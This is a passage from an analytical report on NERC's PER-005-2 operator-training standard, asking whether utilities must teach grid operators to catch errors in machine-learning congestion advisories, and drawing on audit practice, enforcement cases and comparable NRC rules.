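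Part 3.1, which sets the six-month deadline for checking operators on new or modified tasks, is supposed to prevent this.

### What counts as a modified task

The standard doesn't define "modification". When the industry voted on PER-005-1, Puget Sound Energy said it was unclear how large a modification had to be, and that it could be difficult to fit in training for a minor one (NERC, *Consideration of Comments on Initial Ballot*, 2008). The company also asked whether "verify" meant a test on a simulator. The drafters replied that a simulator was optional and that each utility should determine its own process for complying, but they didn't address the size of the modification.

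The closest thing to a definition of a modified task is a note to auditors in NERC's *DRAFT Reliability Standard Audit Worksheet* from January 2014. Under this note, rewording a task for clarity does not modify it if "task performance or knowledge requirements" are unaffected. The note also appears in the *Alberta Reliability Standard Audit Worksheet*, which AESO, the provincial grid operator, issued in April 2026 for PER-005-AB-2, the version of its standard that took effect in December 2019. There it falls under R3, where it bears directly on re-checking operators.

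The note doesn't establish that a tool modifies a task whenever it changes what an operator must know. Under the note, a change that affects neither performance nor knowledge is never a modification, but some changes that do affect them may not be modifications either. A new substation, for example, changes what operators need to know for dozens of tasks, and re-checking everyone on all of them would leave a utility little time for other work. The note also concerns edits to the task list, so it doesn't directly apply when the control room changes and the list doesn't. Neither worksheet is binding. NERC tells utilities to treat its worksheet as a reference and not as a substitute for the standard, and AESO describes its own as "not an authoritative document".

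Still, there is some support for the converse. The note exempts rewording because performance and knowledge stay the same, which suggests that those are what matter. FERC went further in Order 742, summarising the old rule as requiring re-verification "when program content is modified". By that description, adding a course on the advisory would be enough. But this was a one-line summary, not a ruling, and NERC's *Petition of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation* (2014) summarises the same rule as applying to "a modification to the task list".

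The converse lacks a threshold. A workable one would be whether the task now requires a skill that the operator's last check didn't test. A new substation would rarely qualify, because operators would be applying an old skill to a new fact. This threshold is narrower than the note's reference to knowledge, but it would spare utilities constant re-checking and still catch changes that make an old check meaningless.

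### Three changes to the congestion advisory

A first advisory meets this threshold if operators come to depend on it. Operators who used to run a study and do the arithmetic now have to decide whether to accept a figure they did not produce, which the 2019 check did not test. The case is weaker if the procedure still requires them to calculate the cut themselves and use the advisory only for comparison. The utility's wording can also settle the matter. If it lists use of the advisory as a task, part 3.1 applies without any argument about modifications. If it adds the advisory to the existing entry as a condition, that change goes beyond rewording for clarity.

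A retrained model is harder to classify. Suppose the developer retrains the model on another year of data without changing the screen or the procedure. The old version gave poor advice in ice storms. The new version works well in ice but overestimates how much one recently rebuilt plant can relieve the line. Operators who learned to distrust the advisory in ice are now watching for the wrong problem, while those who learned to compare the predicted drop in flow with the actual one can keep doing so. Whether retraining modifies the task therefore depends partly on what the utility taught, because a list of known weaknesses goes out of date much faster than a cross-check.

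Treating every retraining as a modification would be impractical. A utility with 40 operators and a model retrained monthly would have to do 480 checks a year. It might reduce this to 80 by checking everyone twice a year on whichever version was running, but that is still a lot of work for one tool. It would be more sensible to re-check operators only when tests of the new version show that its errors have changed in a way that affects how operators should catch them. An improved version of MISO's risk predictor might qualify, because operators who had learned from the current version's six missed calls how little the absence of a warning meant would have to relearn how far to trust the tool.

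A redesigned display is the change operators are most likely to notice, but it is often the least important, since new colours and menus alter which buttons they press but not how they judge a recommendation. A redesign matters more if it moves the list of outages that the model used from the main screen to a second page. The recommendations are no worse than before, but an operator who used to spot a missing outage at a glance now has to go looking for it. Passing a check on the old screen doesn't show that an operator would look, so the utility has good reason to treat the task as modified.

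Utilities may well get the last two changes backwards, holding a course on the new colours but overlooking the retrained model because nobody on shift could see that it had changed. They also have a reason to call doubtful changes minor, because missing the deadline in part 3.1 is always a Severe violation, while failing to verify a few operators under R3 itself can be a Moderate one.

### When the six months begin

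Even when a utility accepts that an advisory has modified a task, the start of the six months is open to dispute. In an invented example, a utility reviews its task list on January 18, 2027. The congestion advisory goes live on March 1, after a two-hour course on its screens. The list's entry for overloaded lines doesn't mention the advisory. Nobody changes the entry until the next review, on January 17, 2028, when a trainer points out that operators now take the size of the cut from the screen. The revised list takes effect on February 1.

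| What starts the six months | Start | Deadline for checking operators | Time in use by the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators begin doing the task differently | March 1, 2027 | September 1, 2027 | 6 months |
| The utility changes its list | January 17, 2028 | July 17, 2028 | 16½ months |
| The changed list takes effect | February 1, 2028 | August 1, 2028 | 17 months |
| The utility changes its list on the last day allowed for a review | December 31, 2028 | June 30, 2029 | Almost 28 months |

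The last row is possible because the utility has to review its list once each calendar year, which auditors interpret as January 1 to December 31. A utility that holds one review in January can leave the next until the end of the following year. NERC explained in September 2013 that a utility must document a review even if it produces no changes, but the utility could record "no change" in good faith without noticing the advisory.

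For a task that was already on the list, the earliest date has the best support. Under Part 3.1, time runs from when a task is modified, not when the list is. In December 2013, the drafting team told commenters that utilities must verify operators within six months of the change and "cannot wait to do so during their ...", according to NERC. But the severity level depends on the time since the utility modified its list, and NERC's petition refers to new or modified tasks "added to" the list. AESO has auditors count from the "effective date" of the modification, which could mean the day the work changed or the day the new list took effect.

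The list date is probably right if the utility enters the advisory as a separate task. Part 3.1 applies to tasks the utility has identified under part 1.1, and the utility hasn't identified an entirely new task until it lists it.

Even at the earliest date, operators will have used the advisory for six months before anyone has to check them. If, as before, they relieve an overload about once a week and one recommendation in 50 is wrong, they have about a 41% chance of meeting at least one wrong recommendation in those 26 weeks. By the latest deadline in the table, they would have met two or three.

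AESO is stricter about an operator's first check on a task. Its auditors confirm that the check took place before the operator began performing the task alone, or before the standard took effect. In Alberta, a recruit who started in April 2027 would have to pass before relieving a line unsupervised, while a veteran could follow the new advisory until September without being checked again. The recruit's check might not be much better, since it would test the task as the list describes it, and in April the list still doesn't mention the advisory. A utility can avoid this by revising the entry and checking its operators before the tool goes live, but the standard doesn't require it to.

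### A check sheet that shows only correct use

NERC suggests records of capability, supervisor check sheets or the results of learning assessments as evidence of verification. The check sheet needs the employee's name, the date and the task completed. A sheet that reads "Relieve an overloaded line, completed April 14" fits this description, even if the operator only followed the advisory and it happened to be right that day.

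The advisory is nearly always right on a live shift, so a supervisor who watches one overload has a 2% chance of seeing the operator deal with a wrong recommendation. Watching ten overloads raises the chance only to 18%. Supervisors who want to see how an operator responds to a wrong recommendation will have to stage one.

Watching an operator accept a correct recommendation gives the supervisor almost no idea of what the operator would do with a wrong one, because someone who has compared the outages and someone who has merely clicked "accept" may produce exactly the same result. A utility can defend the simple check sheet on the grounds that no check covers every circumstance, and that NERC's drafting team declined to require a simulator in PER-005-1 and left the process to each utility. But a driving test doesn't cover every circumstance either, and a drive on a dry road still gives the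 examiner some idea of how a person would handle ice.

Whether the sheet is adequate therefore depends largely on what the utility has decided the task includes. If its performance standard requires only that the loading return to normal limits, a sheet showing that the operator achieved this would probably count. If its analysis of the task includes deciding whether to accept the recommendation, the supervisor has left part of the task unchecked. The supervisor could easily fix this by handing the operator a printed recommendation with an outage missing and recording on the same sheet what the operator did with it.

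### What the yearly evaluation must examine

In the petition, NERC describes the yearly evaluation under part 1.4 as a judgement of how effective the program is, so a utility has to do more than confirm that its classes took place.

The measure for part 1.4 lists examples of evidence, including instructor observations, trainee and supervisor feedback, course evaluations, learning assessments and internal audit results. AESO adds meeting minutes and the revision history of program documents. Neither list includes override logs, which record when operators rejected an advisory tool's recommendation, or any record of recommendations that turned out to be wrong. Both lists are illustrative, so a utility may use such records, but neither list requires it to.

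Without these records, an evaluation can easily miss tool errors, because trainees and supervisors can't report mistakes they didn't notice. Override logs alone don't solve this, because they leave out the bad advice that operators accepted. Suppose an advisory tool makes 400 recommendations in a year and operators override 12 of them, which suggests that they are using their judgement. The utility then compares the predicted flows with the actual ones and finds that eight recommendations were wrong, of which operators had overridden three. So they followed five bad recommendations and rejected nine good ones, which neither the log nor course feedback would show.

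In 2007, FERC told NERC to determine whether meaningful performance metrics for training were feasible, and in 2010 it proposed to direct a similar study for PER-005-1. The two directives that FERC announced at the start of its discussion in Order 742 don't include this study, and PER-005-2 contains no performance metric for training. A utility can fairly argue that its regulators considered measuring the results of training and left the method of evaluation to the utility.

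For that reason, part 1.4 probably doesn't oblige a utility to search its override logs or compare flows for every recommendation. Ignoring a known problem is harder to justify. If a line stayed over its limit because an operator followed bad advice, and someone wrote a report about it, an evaluation that left out the report would not be a serious attempt to identify needed changes.

### When a utility's own findings bind it

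Suppose the utility does compare the flows and, in December 2027, concludes that its course on overloads needs an exercise in which the tool gives wrong recommendations. Part 1.4 then requires the utility to add the exercise, because it must implement the changes it identifies. Failing to add it would be a Moderate violation, separate from failing to evaluate the program at all.

This argument avoids most of the difficulties with the four premises, because it doesn't depend on showing that "a systematic approach" includes an analysis of skills or that following an advisory is part of a listed task. The utility has decided that its training needs to change, and an explicit requirement obliges it to make the change. For a utility in this position, the duty to teach tool errors is about as firm as PER-005-2 can make it.

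The utility still has a good deal of freedom, because Part 1.4 requires it to implement the changes it identifies, not to fix every gap it notices. It could respond to the five accepted recommendations by improving the display or requiring a separate study before each cut, and decide that training need only explain the new procedure. It could also choose a weak remedy, such as one slide warning that the advisory makes mistakes. The Berlin experiment suggests that the slide would do little, but the utility would have implemented the change it identified, and the next evaluation would have to judge whether it had worked. If a trainee uses a feedback form to ask for practice with wrong recommendations, the utility doesn't have to provide it unless the evaluation adopts the idea.

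Part 1.4 also sets no deadline for making a change. If the utility identified a needed exercise in December 2027, that exercise might still not exist when the next evaluation fell due a year later. The utility would then have a dated record of an unmet need, and if it had done nothing, it would have difficulty arguing that it was still implementing the change.

This gives utilities an incentive not to look. A utility that relies on course feedback may find nothing and so have no obligation, while a more careful one creates an obligation for itself. Staff who understand this might stop comparing flows, or write that the exercise is "worth considering" instead of needed. Even so, a utility that has made the finding must act on it, and one that avoids the question is still at risk because its operators will go on accepting bad advice. According to NERC's record of the 2008 ballot comments, PP&L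 opposed a mandatory training method partly because "training effectiveness will be measured by compliance with existing reliability standards". Leaving a line over its limit may breach those other standards whether or not anyone has evaluated the training.

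## What auditors check and what they could find

Unlike an overloaded line, which shows up on a meter, a gap in operators' training may be visible only in a utility's own files for years. As FERC explains, utilities don't submit their PER-005-2 records to it. They keep them for NERC, the Regional Entity or FERC to inspect, and the Regional Entity's auditors are the outsiders most likely to read them. Whether those auditors notice that a utility teaches operators to use a decision-support tool's screens, but not how the tool can be wrong, depends on which documents they ask for.

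### The status of the audit worksheet

NERC publishes audit worksheets that list the evidence auditors may ask for and the steps they take. Its draft worksheet for PER-005-2 dates from January 2014, five months before FERC approved the standard. The draft mixes old and new wording in places, and NERC may have revised it again before any auditor used it. It is therefore better evidence of what NERC intended than of the exact wording auditors follow today.

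The worksheet isn't binding, and according to a footnote on its first page, auditors are to judge compliance by the language of the standard. A utility that supplies every kind of evidence the worksheet lists may still be in violation, and NERC and the Regional Entity can ask for more evidence. If the worksheet conflicts with a FERC order, the order prevails.

The worksheet's steps for R1 don't mention decision-support tools. An auditor can't cite a utility merely for departing from the worksheet, but a utility can't excuse a gap by pointing out that the worksheet doesn't cover it. For instance, the draft worksheet's only note on trainers is that they needn't be the utility's own staff. An auditor could still ask how competent they are, because FERC held in Order 742 that competent trainers are an enforceable part of R1.

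An auditor also cannot fault a utility just because its task analysis lacks a column from the Department of Energy's sample form. In draft wording from June 2007, NERC (2007) described the standard's references as ways to implement it, but not the only ones.

### The steps of an audit

The utility first explains in its own words how it complies with R1 and attaches its evidence. The auditor then checks each of the requirement's four parts.

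For part 1.1, the auditor asks for the task list, the method used to create it, and proof of a review each calendar year, such as meeting minutes or a dated list. The auditor then checks that the utility followed its own method. If that method defines tasks by outcome rather than by tool, "relieve an overloaded line" is a valid entry, and NERC provides no master list for the auditor to compare against the utility's.

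For part 1.2, the auditor chooses some training materials and judges whether they "support" the task list. A lesson on either the congestion advisory's screens or its errors supports the task of relieving an overload. The auditor may not see that lesson, though. If a utility has 40 lessons and the auditor picks five at random, the overload lesson has a 12.5% chance of being included.

For part 1.3, the auditor picks operators from an organisation chart and looks for their names in the attendance logs for training on their tasks. The measure calls for the names of the people trained, the title of the training and the date. A log entry for "Congestion advisory, March 1" could refer to two hours of training on the tool's menus or on its wrong recommendations.

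For part 1.4, the auditor looks for evidence of the yearly evaluation and a list of the changes it identified, then examines training materials for "reasonable assurance" that the utility made those changes. This is the only part for which the auditor routinely compares the utility's conclusions about its training with what it then taught. If the yearly evaluation records that operators need practice with wrong recommendations, the auditor can check the training materials for that practice. The auditor may never see the same finding in a task analysis, because the draft's list of requested evidence doesn't include task analyses.

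### Three principles and no required model

The auditor also considers whether the program as a whole follows the three principles of assessing training needs, conducting the training, and evaluating it. NERC's drafting team cited the same principles in reply to commenters who asked about support staff and generator dispatchers. The draft worksheet applies them to system operators too, which helps a utility that wants to keep its analysis short.

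A utility can fail an audit if it never assessed what its operators needed to learn, since the draft labels the first principle "analysis". It can't fail for lacking a document called "design phase", because auditors are not to measure it against ADDIE or any other particular framework. The principle requires the utility to make an assessment but doesn't require the assessment to be right. Minutes of a meeting at which trainers and shift supervisors discussed the overload task might be enough, even if nobody mentioned the advisory.

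NERC has asked auditors to look more deeply under another standard. ReliabilityFirst's *CIP 014 Update* (2022) describes a guide for auditing CIP-014, the standard on protecting critical substations from physical attack. The first audit worksheet was written on the assumption that auditors would rely on a third party's verification of the utility's risk assessment. The later guide directs them to examine the technical work, including whether the utility's grid model is complete and uses suitable load levels. NERC could publish a similar guide for training, with a question about how operators check the tools they depend on. Its basis would be weaker, because CIP-014 explicitly requires a risk assessment, while R1's duty to analyse skills comes from the phrase "a systematic approach".

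### Audits that leave R1 out

Under the draft worksheet, auditors can leave R1 out of an audit entirely, read the training records of every system operator, or do something in between, depending on the risk to the grid. For R2, which covers transmission owners' control-center staff, auditors also consider the utility's management practices and internal controls, so a utility with a well-run training department could get a lighter audit.

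Texas RE, a Regional Entity, uses an oversight plan for each utility. The plan lists the requirements that best illustrate the utility's risks, but Texas RE warns that the utility must also comply with requirements not listed there. The plan can change with the facts. A control room that has begun to depend on a machine-learning advisory arguably presents a new risk, which would be a reason to include R1 in the next audit. But Texas RE would have to know about the advisory, and the evidence requested for R1 in the draft would not necessarily reveal it.

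### Alberta's worksheet

AESO's April 2026 worksheet is much more recent than NERC's draft, but most of its steps for R1 are similar. Alberta's auditors also verify, separately from the four parts, that the utility used a systematic approach and that its program includes plans for initial and continuing training. Alberta's R1 doesn't mention continuing training, but FERC found that any systematic approach inherently includes a duty to provide it.

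Auditors could also learn more from AESO's examples of evidence, which include design notes, descriptions of the training program and course design documents. Any of these could show why a utility left tool errors out of a course, while a set of slides shows only the omission.

The strongest language about analysis is in a note to auditors under R5, the requirement on operations support staff. AESO repeats the three principles there, confirms that utilities needn't use ADDIE, and calls the analysis phase "the foundational element" for all the design, teaching and evaluation that follow. It adds that undocumented methods "may suggest a systematic approach was not sufficiently utilized".

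The space for a similar note under R1 is blank. The R5 note seems relevant to R1 too, because it describes a systematic approach in general terms and R1 uses the same phrase. It would also be odd if analysis were the basis of training for outage planners but optional for the people who operate the grid. A utility could still infer that AESO wants auditors to probe the analysis only for support staff. A plausible reason for the difference is that R5 doesn't require a separate task list or separate training materials, so auditors need another way to tell whether the training was systematic.

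The note applies directly to some advisories. Alberta's support staff include people who coordinate or assess outages for the current or next day. If a utility there used a tool like the California ISO's, which analyses next-day outage requests, it would have to show auditors how it determined the effect of these staff members' jobs on real-time tasks.

### How severe a missing topic would be

The severity level of an R1 violation and the requirement's risk factor help set the starting range for a penalty. NERC's *Violation Risk Factor and Violation Severity Level Justifications* defines the four severity levels in general terms. The table shows these definitions beside the failures that NERC lists for R1 in the standard.

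| Level | General meaning | Failures listed for R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Lower | Almost meets the full intent | None |
| Moderate | Meets most of the intent | Not reviewing the task list; not evaluating the program; not making the changes identified |
| High | Meets some of the intent, but not most of it | Not using a systematic approach; not basing materials on the task list |
| Severe | Does not substantively meet the intent | Having no task list; not delivering training based on it |

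None of these entries describes a topic missing from otherwise complete training. By the general definitions, such a gap belongs at the Lower level, but R1 has no Lower level. Suppose a utility has 40 sound lessons and lacks only one on cross-checking its congestion advisory. To cite the omission, an auditor would have to call it a failure to use a systematic approach, which is a High violation and implies that the program misses most of what R1 is for. That is hard to argue from one missing topic, but easier if the omission reveals that the utility never analysed its tasks or ignored what it found.

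The drafting team's explanation of R2 gives such an auditor some support. R2 requires the same method as R1, and the team reasoned that a utility that trained its operators inadequately would have failed to use a systematic approach. By that reasoning, an auditor could start from something operators can't do and work back to a violation. But in explaining why R1 has only a medium risk factor, the team said that a utility could develop a training program without a systematic approach. That makes R1 look more like a rule about method, which a utility could break even if its operators were well trained.

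The severity levels can't determine whether a duty exists. Under a FERC guideline that NERC applied, a severity level should not expand the requirement, and it would be just as strange to read a missing level as removing part of it.

### What auditors have cited

*NERC Case Notes*, the law firm White & Case's summaries of enforcement cases, describe two audits that found violations of PER-005-1, one for tasks missing from a list and the other for missing training records. The auditors did not object to the content of a lesson in either case.

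In October 2013, the Western Electricity Coordinating Council (WECC), the Regional Entity for the West, audited the Bonneville Power Administration, a federal agency with about 15,000 circuit miles of transmission lines. WECC compared Bonneville's task list with a definition of a reliability-related task, interviewed the system operators, and concluded that the list left out key tasks. It found a violation because, without a sufficient list, nobody could verify that operators were capable of every task they performed. When assessing the risk, WECC gave Bonneville credit for its history of training operators in more than the list contained.

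WECC rated the violation Severe, reasoning that Bonneville had failed to create a sufficient list. The severity table in PER-005-2 mentions only having no list, but an auditor who followed WECC's approach would treat a badly incomplete list the same way. By analogy, an auditor might treat an analysis that ignored an important advisory as a failure to use a systematic approach. The analogy is far from perfect, because Bonneville had omitted whole tasks and WECC thought its list "severely deficient".

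Bonneville paid no penalty, but it is a federal agency, so this doesn't mean WECC thought the matter trivial. In a later case about Bonneville's equipment ratings, NERC (2019) cited a 2014 appeals court decision that regulators can't fine federal agencies under section 215 of the Federal Power Act.

The other audit was of Rochester Public Utilities, which mainly supplies a single city. The Regional Entity, MRO, found 12 tasks on the utility's list but training records for only four, all related to restoring the system. For the other eight, the utility produced daily logs that showed operators doing the work. MRO decided that the logs did not prove that the utility had trained its operators or verified that they could do the tasks correctly. Rochester paid $10,000.

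By MRO's reasoning, even hundreds of log entries showing that operators relieved overloads with an advisory's help would not prove that the operators could do the task correctly. MRO did, however, accept Rochester's logs as a sign of some competence when it judged the risk.

Both violations ran from April 2013 into 2017, continuing after PER-005-2 replaced the old standard in July 2016. Rochester's gap had existed for more than three years, during which operators did the work routinely and nobody had to report an event.

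A closer precedent for a complaint about content comes from an older standard, PER-002-0. White & Case's *NERC Case Notes* on that standard include an audit of Alcoa Power Generating's Tapoco Division by SERC, the Regional Entity for the Southeast. SERC found a Lower-level violation because the training program had no set of objectives. An auditor today would have trouble repeating that finding because PER-005-2, unlike PER-002-0, doesn't explicitly require objectives.

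Auditors can also find poor training when they look for the cause of another violation. NERC (2019) describes 12 instances in which Duke Energy companies let generating units stray from their voltage schedules or failed to notify the transmission operator. SERC attributed all 12 partly to inadequate operator training, and nine also to inadequate alarms and alarm-response procedures. It treated them as violations of the voltage standard, and may not have been able to cite a training violation because PER-005-2 doesn't cover operators stationed at power plants. If an overload persisted because a system operator followed bad advice, it could likewise come before a Regional Entity as a violation of the rules on operating limits.

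The absence of published cases about tool errors is weak evidence that auditors accept gaps in training on them. Minor problems already get less scrutiny than serious ones, and NERC's *Petition for Approval of CMEP ROP Revisions* proposed to reduce it further. Problems that utilities had properly logged themselves would skip the usual screening and reporting, and NERC and FERC would review other minor cases only by exception. Under such a system, if a utility noticed that it had never taught its operators to check an advisory and then trained them to do it, there might be no public record.

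### Passing an audit and complying with R1

An auditor's finding of no violation is based on a sample of the records and does not establish that the whole program complies. Under NERC's draft worksheet, each utility is responsible for verifying its own compliance. The utility must keep evidence from the past three years or since its last audit, whichever period is longer.

The Regional Entity can also review the training outside a scheduled audit, through a spot check or an investigation. Texas RE does not have to update a utility's oversight plan before an unscheduled audit or investigation, so a utility whose plan omits R1 could still be checked on it.

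An auditor choosing from 40 lessons has no particular reason to pick the one on overloads. After an operator has followed bad advice, an investigator would start with the advisory, ask what the operator had learned about it, and want to see the analysis behind the lesson. The same files could pass an audit and later support a finding of violation, even though R1 had not changed.

An auditor's criticism doesn't prove a breach. AESO's form has separate spaces for findings, areas of concern, recommendations and positive observations. An auditor who recommends an exercise in which the tool gives wrong advice may therefore consider it good practice without believing that R1 requires it.

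### Three invented utilities

Suppose three utilities, Alder, Birch and Cedar, use the congestion advisory from the earlier example. Each lists relieving an overloaded line as a task, reviews its list every year, teaches a lesson on overloads that includes the advisory's screens, and keeps full attendance records. They differ in how they have dealt with the advisory's errors:

- **Alder** analysed the task and wrote that operators must be able to recognise a wrong recommendation, but it never taught them to.
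- **Birch** wrote that its operators don't need this skill, because they must run a separate study, with its own outage data, before every cut.
- **Cedar** analysed the task in 2019, before it had the advisory, and has not considered the question since. Its operators now take the size of the cut from the screen.

| Utility | Ordinary audit | Audit that includes the analysis and interviews with operators | Position under R1 |
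|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | Pass | Area of concern or recommendation; possibly a High violation | Probably in breach |
| Birch | Pass | Pass, if operators really run the study | Complies, if the study is an independent check |
| Cedar | Pass | Recommendation; a High violation is less likely | Doubtful |

In an ordinary audit the three look the same. Their lessons support their task lists, their operators attended, and their evaluations took place.

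Alder is most at risk from a closer audit. If the auditor asks how it assessed its training needs, Alder would have to hand over an analysis that lists a skill missing from its lesson to answer honestly. Alder can reply that part 1.2 requires only materials based on the task list, which it has, and the auditor may record only an area of concern. Or the auditor could find that a utility that disregards its own analysis isn't using a systematic approach. That is the better reading of R1, given what NERC told FERC about the purpose of the analysis, but an auditor might hesitate to find a High violation over one skill. The finding would be much easier to support if Alder had recorded the missing exercise as a needed change in its yearly evaluation, because the ordinary steps of the audit should then reveal that Alder never made the change.

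Birch should pass either way. It assessed the need, gave a reason and kept a record, so an auditor has little basis for substituting another opinion. Birch is more vulnerable if the record is wrong. An auditor might learn from operators that they skip the study during storms, or from an engineer that the study and the advisory get their outage data from the same database. The auditor would then probably recommend that Birch revisit its decision. R1 requires a systematic approach but doesn't require every conclusion to be correct, so an honest mistake is not automatically a breach. The mistake becomes harder to defend if Birch learns of it and ignores it in the next evaluation. Birch must also teach operators what to do when the study and the advisory disagree, since its whole case depends on that.

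Cedar is the hardest to judge. It has a documented analysis, so it can show an auditor that it assessed its needs, and the auditor would most likely advise it to update the analysis. Interviews could make matters worse, as they did for Bonneville, but Bonneville's operators were performing tasks missing from its list, and Cedar's list includes the overload task. If the advisory has modified that task, Cedar may also have missed the six-month deadline for re-checking its operators. If Cedar had never analysed the task at all, it would fail the first of the three principles, and a High violation would be a real possibility.

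Whether Cedar complies with R1 is less clear than whether it would pass an audit. Its operators depend on the advisory, so they need a skill that Cedar never identified. A utility that must identify the skills its tasks require can hardly rely indefinitely on a description of how people worked in 2019. Cedar's best defence is that R1 doesn't specify how detailed an analysis must be. It could resolve the doubt by having a few operators and a trainer talk through the task as they now perform it. If they found a reliable separate check, Cedar could record it as Birch did. Otherwise, its analysis would be the same as Alder's, and Cedar would need to change the lesson.

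## How rules that name tool failures compare

A utility can also argue that if NERC had wanted operators to learn how decision-support tools fail, it would have said so in PER-005-2. The standard mentions neither the tools nor their errors, and regulators usually name a subject they want trainers to cover. NERC does this in other standards, and European Union law names both the limits of AI systems and people's tendency to over-rely on them.

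### A standard that names its subject

The best example from NERC's own rules is PER-006-1, *Specific Training for Personnel*, which took effect in April 2021. Its only requirement is that a company that operates generators train the plant staff who control them in real time on the "operational functionality" of protection systems and remedial action schemes that affect the plant's output. Protection systems detect faults such as short circuits and disconnect the faulty equipment. Remedial action schemes detect certain predetermined conditions on the grid and respond automatically, for example by tripping a generator.

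An auditor can apply this rule easily because its text names the subject, and the severity of a violation depends on how many of the plant's staff missed the training. A company that taught its plant staff everything except protection systems would clearly be in violation, whereas R1 of PER-005-2 has no severity level for a missing topic. NERC also names a subject for system operators, whom R1 covers. EOP-005, its standard on restoring the grid after a blackout, requires annual restoration training.

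The *Petition of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation for Approval of Proposed* (2016) explains why NERC wanted PER-006-1. An older standard, PRC-001, required utilities and generator operators to "be familiar with the purpose and limitations of Protection System schemes". Companies didn't know which staff had to be familiar with the schemes, or whether those people needed a course or just a reference document. NERC argued that rules about equipment this important should set clear obligations. A utility can fairly argue that nobody has set a clear obligation about tool errors.

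But PER-006-1 supports the utility less than it first appears to. PER-005-2 doesn't cover plant staff, because R6 applies only to dispatchers at central locations, so NERC needed a new rule for them. The new rule also has no task list and doesn't require a systematic approach to training, so only its wording could determine what the training had to cover.

A rule that names a subject doesn't necessarily require training on how it fails, either. In PER-006-1, NERC replaced "purpose and limitations" with "operational functionality". Its suggested topics include the purpose of protective relays, the zones they protect, their power supply and the breakers they open. An instructor could easily discuss a relay that fails to trip under these topics, but could also cover them all without mentioning one. If NERC required training on the "operational functionality" of decision-support tools, a utility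 might satisfy the rule by showing operators the screens, without teaching them how the tools fail.

### Protection systems and R1

PER-006-1 replaced the old duty only for plant staff. For system operators, NERC told FERC that the existing rules on certification and training already did the job, including R1 of PER-005-2, which doesn't mention protection systems. Its reasoning about R1 had three steps:

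1. R1 requires a training program based on the operators' real-time tasks.
2. The exams for operators' NERC certificates show that those tasks involve protection systems and remedial action schemes.
3. The programs "must thus include training on topics related to Protection Systems and RAS" (remedial action schemes).

NERC also wrote that when a utility verifies an operator's capability under R3, it must confirm that the operator understands the "functions and limitations" of the relevant protection systems.

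This is the best evidence against the argument from silence. NERC read requirements that never name a specific technical subject as covering that subject and its limitations, and it used the word "must" both times. FERC accepted the result in Order 847, *Coordination of Protection Systems for Performance During Faults and Specific Training for* (2018), finding that PER-006-1 and the existing training standards together ensure that the necessary staff understand the purpose and limitations of protection systems. FERC had only recorded NERC's reasoning about the 32 hours, but here it stated the conclusion as its own. It referred to the training standards as a group and did not single out R1.

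The same reasoning applies to the congestion advisory. If operators use it to relieve overloaded lines, their training must include it, and a supervisor who verifies their capability must confirm that they understand its limitations, including its dependence on accurate outage data.

A utility can dispute the comparison on three grounds. First, NERC had industry-wide evidence for its second step, because it bases the certification exams on a survey of operators' jobs. Evidence that operators depend on an advisory would have to come from each utility's own control room. Second, NERC was changing two definitions so that utilities had to consider the functions and limitations of protection systems in their next-day studies and in the real-time assessments that transmission operators must perform at least every 30 minutes. Those changes tied protection systems to operators' work through other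 mandatory standards, but an advisory may have no such tie. Third, NERC was explaining why nothing would be lost by retiring a rule that had explicitly required knowledge of protection systems' limitations, whereas no rule has ever explicitly covered tool errors.

These differences make the case for training on advisories weaker than the case for training on protection systems. But the fact that R1 doesn't name advisories still doesn't show that it requires no training on them, because R1 doesn't name protection systems either. NERC based its view on whether the operators' tasks involved the equipment. It was more cautious about reliability coordinators, saying only that their tasks "may include" some related to protection systems, which suggests that it expected the training to follow the task list.

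Another difference favours training on advisories. A protection system acts on the grid by itself, so it can work properly even if the operator doesn't understand it. A mistaken advisory affects the grid only if an operator acts on it or fails to act because of it.

### The staff who maintain the software

The utility could also point to NERC's 2014 decision not to require training for the staff who maintain control-room software. FERC had told NERC only to consider the idea, because it wasn't sure how much these staff affected reliability. Among 208 past events, NERC's analysts found only two in which a lack of training had led to a loss of control-room software or its data. The analysts concluded that the staff should receive training, but that the evidence didn't justify requiring it under PER-005, according to the *Petition of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation for Approval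 of Proposed* (2014). Seven regional grid operators, including ERCOT, MISO and the California ISO, told FERC that leaving these staff out was proper.

NERC's 2014 decision not to require training for the staff who keep the tools accurate is poor evidence that utilities have no duty to teach operators how the tools fail. A utility might argue that if NERC saw no need to train those staff, it can hardly have meant operators to learn about tool errors. But leaving those staff out makes operators' training more important, because the operator may be the only person covered by the standard who can catch a wrong recommendation before it affects the grid. That doesn't in itself create a duty to teach tool errors.

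NERC said it would keep assessing whether these staff need mandatory training. The software events behind the 2014 decision all involved the loss of a tool, so a useful reassessment would have to count cases in which the software kept running and misled someone.

### The nuclear rules

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also regulates training by method. It requires nuclear plants to use a "systems approach to training" and, unlike NERC, defines the term in a binding rule, 10 CFR 55.4. The definition, which FindLaw reproduces and the NRC restates in its guidance, has five elements:

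1. a systematic analysis of the jobs people will perform;
2. learning objectives that come from the analysis and describe what trainees should be able to do after training;
3. training designed and delivered on the basis of those objectives;
4. an evaluation of how well trainees master the objectives during training;
5. an evaluation and revision of the training based on how trained people perform on the job.

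The binding nuclear definition mentions learning objectives and an analysis of the job, whereas a utility can argue that PER-005-2 mentions neither. The definition's second and third elements amount to premise 4, because they carry the findings of the analysis into the training. But none of the five elements mentions control-room displays or their failures, so the definition leaves out tool errors just as R1 does.

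NUREG-0711, the NRC's guide for staff who review how well a plant's design suits the people who run it, lists failure modes among its examples of what operators need to know about the control-room interface. Its other examples include the interface's structure and functions, the errors people make in using it, and ways to recover. Learning objectives should also cover how operators interact with the plant and with other people. Training should give operators rules for interpreting the symptoms of a failure, and get rid of old rules that don't suit the new design.

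The guide is just as specific about instruments and controls that have partly failed. Operators should understand how and why the equipment might degrade, watch its performance to recognise the problem, compensate for it, and move smoothly to a backup. A trainer who applied this to the congestion advisory would teach operators that its outage data may be incomplete, that a smaller drop in flow than predicted is a symptom, and that the backup is a separate study.

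The NRC suggests equally awkward cases for testing a new control room. In one, a steam generator tube ruptures while the radiation monitors that would normally detect it aren't working. The remaining signs are slight changes in pressure and level, which operators might attribute to something else. This closely resembles an advisory that misses an event, because the operators have to notice a problem without the signal they expect. The NRC also warns companies not to fill their tests with scenarios they expect to go well. The tests are meant to check the control room's design, but a trainer could use them too.

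The NRC spelled out this content in guidance, which weakens a utility's argument that the agency did so because it evidently didn't trust the method to produce it. The criteria in the training chapter are "provided as information", and guides in this series can't create legal requirements. The NRC's *Training Review Criteria and Procedures*, a draft published for comment in July 2026, helps staff check compliance with the binding definition and disclaims any binding effect of its own.

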